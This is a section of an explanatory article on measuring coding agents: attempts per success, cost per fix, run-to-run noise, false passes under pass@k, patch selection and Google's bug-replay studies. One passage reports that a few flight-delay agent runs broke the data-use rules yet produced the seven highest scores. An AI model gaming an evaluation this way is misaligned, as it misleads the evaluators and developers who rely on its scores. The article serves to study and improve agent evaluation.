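$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} j\,(1-p)^{j-1}p=\frac{1}{p}$$

An agent that passes a task half the time needs two attempts on average, and one that passes a tenth of the time needs ten. This calculation doesn't work with the average pass rate of a whole benchmark. If an agent has a pass rate of 0.9 on one task and 0.1 on another, it needs an average of (1.1 + 10) / 2, or about 5.6, attempts per task, whereas calculating from the average pass rate of 0.5 would give two.

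Tasks that the agent never solves are a bigger problem. For them *p* may be zero and the expected number infinite, so evaluators stop after a fixed budget. If they then average only over the solved tasks, an agent can look better by failing. Here are two invented agents with ten bugs and up to ten attempts at each:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs solved | 4 | 10 |
| Average attempts on solved bugs | 1 | 4 |
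| All attempts, including those on unsolved bugs | 64 | 40 |
| Attempts per solved bug | 16 | 4 |

Agent A seems four times as good on the second row but is four times worse on the last. An evaluator who reports attempts to first success should therefore also report the budget and the number of unsolved tasks. A median also works if more than half the tasks were solved, since an unsolved task can count as "more than ten".

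Attempts also differ in price. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends dividing the total cost by the number of successes, with the total including failed attempts, recovery from errors and the time people spend on review. Suppose one agent costs $2 per attempt and fixes the bug a quarter of the time, while another costs $6 and fixes it half the time. The first agent costs $8 per fix and the second $12. But if a developer has to read every patch, at $20 per patch, the first agent costs $88 per fix and the second $52.

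The agent software can affect the price more than the choice of model. In one comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the same job on the same model cost $0.08 per run with the agent program pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. Most of the difference came from how much of the input the model's host could reuse from earlier requests and bill at a discount.

### How much identical runs differ

Most published scores come from a single run of each task. To test how reliable such scores are, Bjarnason and colleagues combined three open models with two agent programs and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 Verified tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories.

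For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym, for instance, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A researcher who compared its worst run with its best could report a five-point improvement even though the agent had not changed.

Scores varied at least as much as before when the temperature was set to 0, even though the model then always picks the likeliest word, which should remove the randomness. Rounding in the model's calculations depends on the hardware and on how the computer groups requests, and a tiny difference can change a word. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average with R2E-Gym from 34.4% to 19.2%. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore be measuring a weaker agent without getting a steadier score.

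In a task about Django's pagination code, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

The size of this noise determines how many runs a comparison needs. Let σ be the standard deviation of an agent's score from run to run and Δ the difference to be detected. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, each agent needs about

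$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of the whole benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the numbers for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they had observed:

| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
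| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. To confirm a one-point gain at the median noise level, an evaluator would need 36 runs of 500 tasks for each of two agents, or 36,000 attempts in total. Few laboratories would pay for that, so small gains on a leaderboard generally go unconfirmed.

The best of these models solved about 64% of the tasks, and noise shrinks as scores approach 100%. At 95%, the standard deviation over 500 tasks can't exceed about one point if the attempts are independent. That limit is about twice the half-point gap between Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on Verified.

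More runs give a better estimate of how an agent does on these 500 tasks, but not of how it would do on another 500 bugs.

A team that tests agents on one job of its own gets noisier results, because it can't average over hundreds of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and repeated each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Results typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs each, the weaker agent did better in 28% to 44% of the possible comparisons.

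### More attempts, more false passes

Every further attempt is also a further chance for a wrong patch to slip past the tests. Suppose an agent can't fix a certain bug, but each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a wrong patch that passes. The chance of at least one false pass in ten independent attempts is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

So pass@10 would credit the agent with 40% of a bug that it can't fix at all.

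The effect on a benchmark depends on the mix of tasks. Imagine 100 bugs, of which the agent always fixes 60 correctly and can never fix the other 40. On those 40, each attempt again has a 5% chance of a false pass:

| Attempts per bug | Bugs really fixed | False passes | Score | Share of the score that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2 | 62% | 3% |
| 5 | 60 | 9 | 69% | 13% |
| 10 | 60 | 16 | 76% | 21% |
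| 20 | 60 | 26 | 86% | 30% |

The score rises by 24 points although the agent fixes no additional bugs. The easy bugs produce their correct passes right away, so any new passes after that come from the hard bugs.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this pattern on HumanEval. They let models try until a solution passed the original tests, then checked that solution with a much larger set of tests. The share of wrong solutions grew with the number of attempts. They also scored the results, adding 1 point for each correct solution and subtracting a penalty for each false pass. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty.

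The 40% figure is close to a worst case because it applies the same risk of a false pass to every unfixable bug. If the agent's wrong patches always pass the tests for 5% of those bugs and never pass for the rest, ten attempts produce false passes on no more bugs than one attempt does. Real tests fall somewhere between these two cases. An evaluator has to check the passing patches from later attempts, as well as those from the first, to find out where.

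Repeated attempts can also make up for tests that are too strict. An agent that picks a different name for its helper function each time may eventually choose `get_annotation` and pass pylint-4551. The pass is deserved but lucky, and the task would still count as unsolved under pass^k, which requires every attempt to pass.

Whether strong or weak models appear more prone to false passes depends on the measure. Stroebl and colleagues found that among solutions that passed, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, instead measured the share of wrong solutions that passed. On HumanEval, this share rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because a strong model writes few wrong solutions, but those it does write are harder to catch.

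### Choosing among several patches

A developer usually wants one patch, so a system that makes ten attempts has to choose one. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of a system whose best sample is picked by an oracle with advance access to the tests. No such oracle exists for a new bug, because the developer's tests haven't been written yet. If an evaluator uses the hidden tests both to choose the patch and to grade it, the result is pass@k, whatever the score is called.

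When an agent produces several patches, the choice of which to submit has to be based on evidence available before grading, such as the project's existing tests, tests the agent wrote, a vote among the patches or a language model's assessment. In the Codex experiments, the fine-tuned model Codex-S solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one sample. Choosing among 100 samples by the probability the model assigned to each raised this to 44.5%, and using the hidden tests to choose raised it to 77.5%.

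Iyengar derived a formula for the gain from a judge that makes mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt produces a correct patch, *u* the chance that the judge accepts a correct patch and *v* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The judge then accepts a share *s* = *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v* of all patches. If the system submits one of the accepted patches at random, and nothing if the judge rejects them all, its chance of success after *k* attempts is

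$$\frac{pu}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the judge accepts at least one patch, and it approaches 1 as *k* grows. The fraction in front is the share of accepted patches that are correct. More attempts don't change it, so it sets a ceiling. With *p* = 0.3, *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Attempts | No judge | Fallible judge | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
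| 1 | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 48% | 66% |
| 10 | 30% | 63% | 97% |
| Unlimited | 30% | 63% | 100% |

With a single attempt, the fallible judge lowers the success rate because it rejects some correct patches and there is no other attempt to replace them. Iyengar found the same on SWE-bench Verified, using 22 stored runs for each of 492 tasks and a language model that estimated the probability that a patch was correct. Rejecting every patch with an estimate below 50% lowered the single-attempt success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. His planning method selected no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

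However, a company that would rather get no patch than a wrong one may want a strict judge even for a single attempt.

Adding judges or agents helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were judged correct by at least six of eight language models. Choosing the most common answer has a similar weakness. In mathematics samples from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, at least one answer was right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%. On Verified, 26 of the 500 tasks had not been solved by any of 175 submitted systems, so no method of choosing among their patches would have helped on those tasks.

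Hacked solutions are a particular danger when the system keeps the highest-scoring attempt. Only 10 of the 312 flight-delay runs in the main comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka broke the rules on using data, but they included the seven highest scores. With those runs rejected, keeping the best of three attempts still improved the typical result, but three attempts were far too few to show which agent was better.

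### Google's replay of its own bugs

Google's 2025 study shows how far the count of passing patches can be from the count of correct ones after many attempts. Rondon and colleagues gave their agent, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, up to 25 steps in each of its 20 attempts per bug. They then read the passing patches and judged which were equivalent to the human fix:

| Source of the report | Bugs | At least one passing patch | At least one equivalent patch |
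|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Sanitizers (tools that detect memory errors and similar faults) | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| A tool that finds tests which depend on the order they run in | 50 | 68% | 24% |

In total, about 93 bugs had a passing patch, and 57 had one equivalent to the developer's. For the other 36, or 39% of the bugs counted as solved, none of the passing patches was equivalent.

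The gap is widest for the order-dependent tests, where the check was weakest. The grader ran the tests only in the order that had failed, so a patch could fix that order, leave others broken, and still pass. For human-reported bugs, the developers' own tests were stricter, and most of the solved bugs had an equivalent patch.

Some of the differing patches may be right, so the gap doesn't measure false passes. But a bug counted in the last column if just one of 20 attempts produced an equivalent patch, so a developer given one of the passing patches for that bug at random might have got a wrong one.

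*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) continued the work at Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 174 bugs reported by people. A single attempt passed the hidden tests 11.29% of the time, and 27.01% of the bugs had at least one pass in 20 attempts. If every attempt on every bug had an independent 11.29% chance of passing, 91% of the bugs would have had at least one pass. Instead, the agent never passed on 127 of the bugs, and it passed about 42% of the time on the other 47.

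Even if the agent had solved each of the 47 bugs on the first try, it would still have made 2,540 attempts on the other 127, for a total of about 55 attempts per solved bug. Cambronero and colleagues therefore tried to predict, without using the hidden tests, which bugs were worth attempting and which patches were worth showing to a developer.

Before the attempts, one language model read each bug report and estimated the agent's chance of success. After the attempts, the system dropped patches that broke the build or existing tests. Another model then used the report and the original code to describe what a correct fix should do, and compared each remaining patch with that description. This model accepted 28% of the failing patches when it had a description and 64% when it did not.

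The strictest selection raised the share of patches that passed from 11% to 53%, but left only 12 of the 174 bugs with any patch. A more lenient setting left 25 bugs with a patch, and 35% of the patches passed. Which setting is better depends on how much a developer's time costs compared with an unfixed bug.

The reports for 50 bugs found by sanitizers each included a test that reproduced the fault, so the agent's patches could be tested before anyone read them. People then compared the passing patches with the human fixes and judged only about half acceptable. A developer willing to read four passing patches for the same bug would have found an acceptable one 74% of the time.
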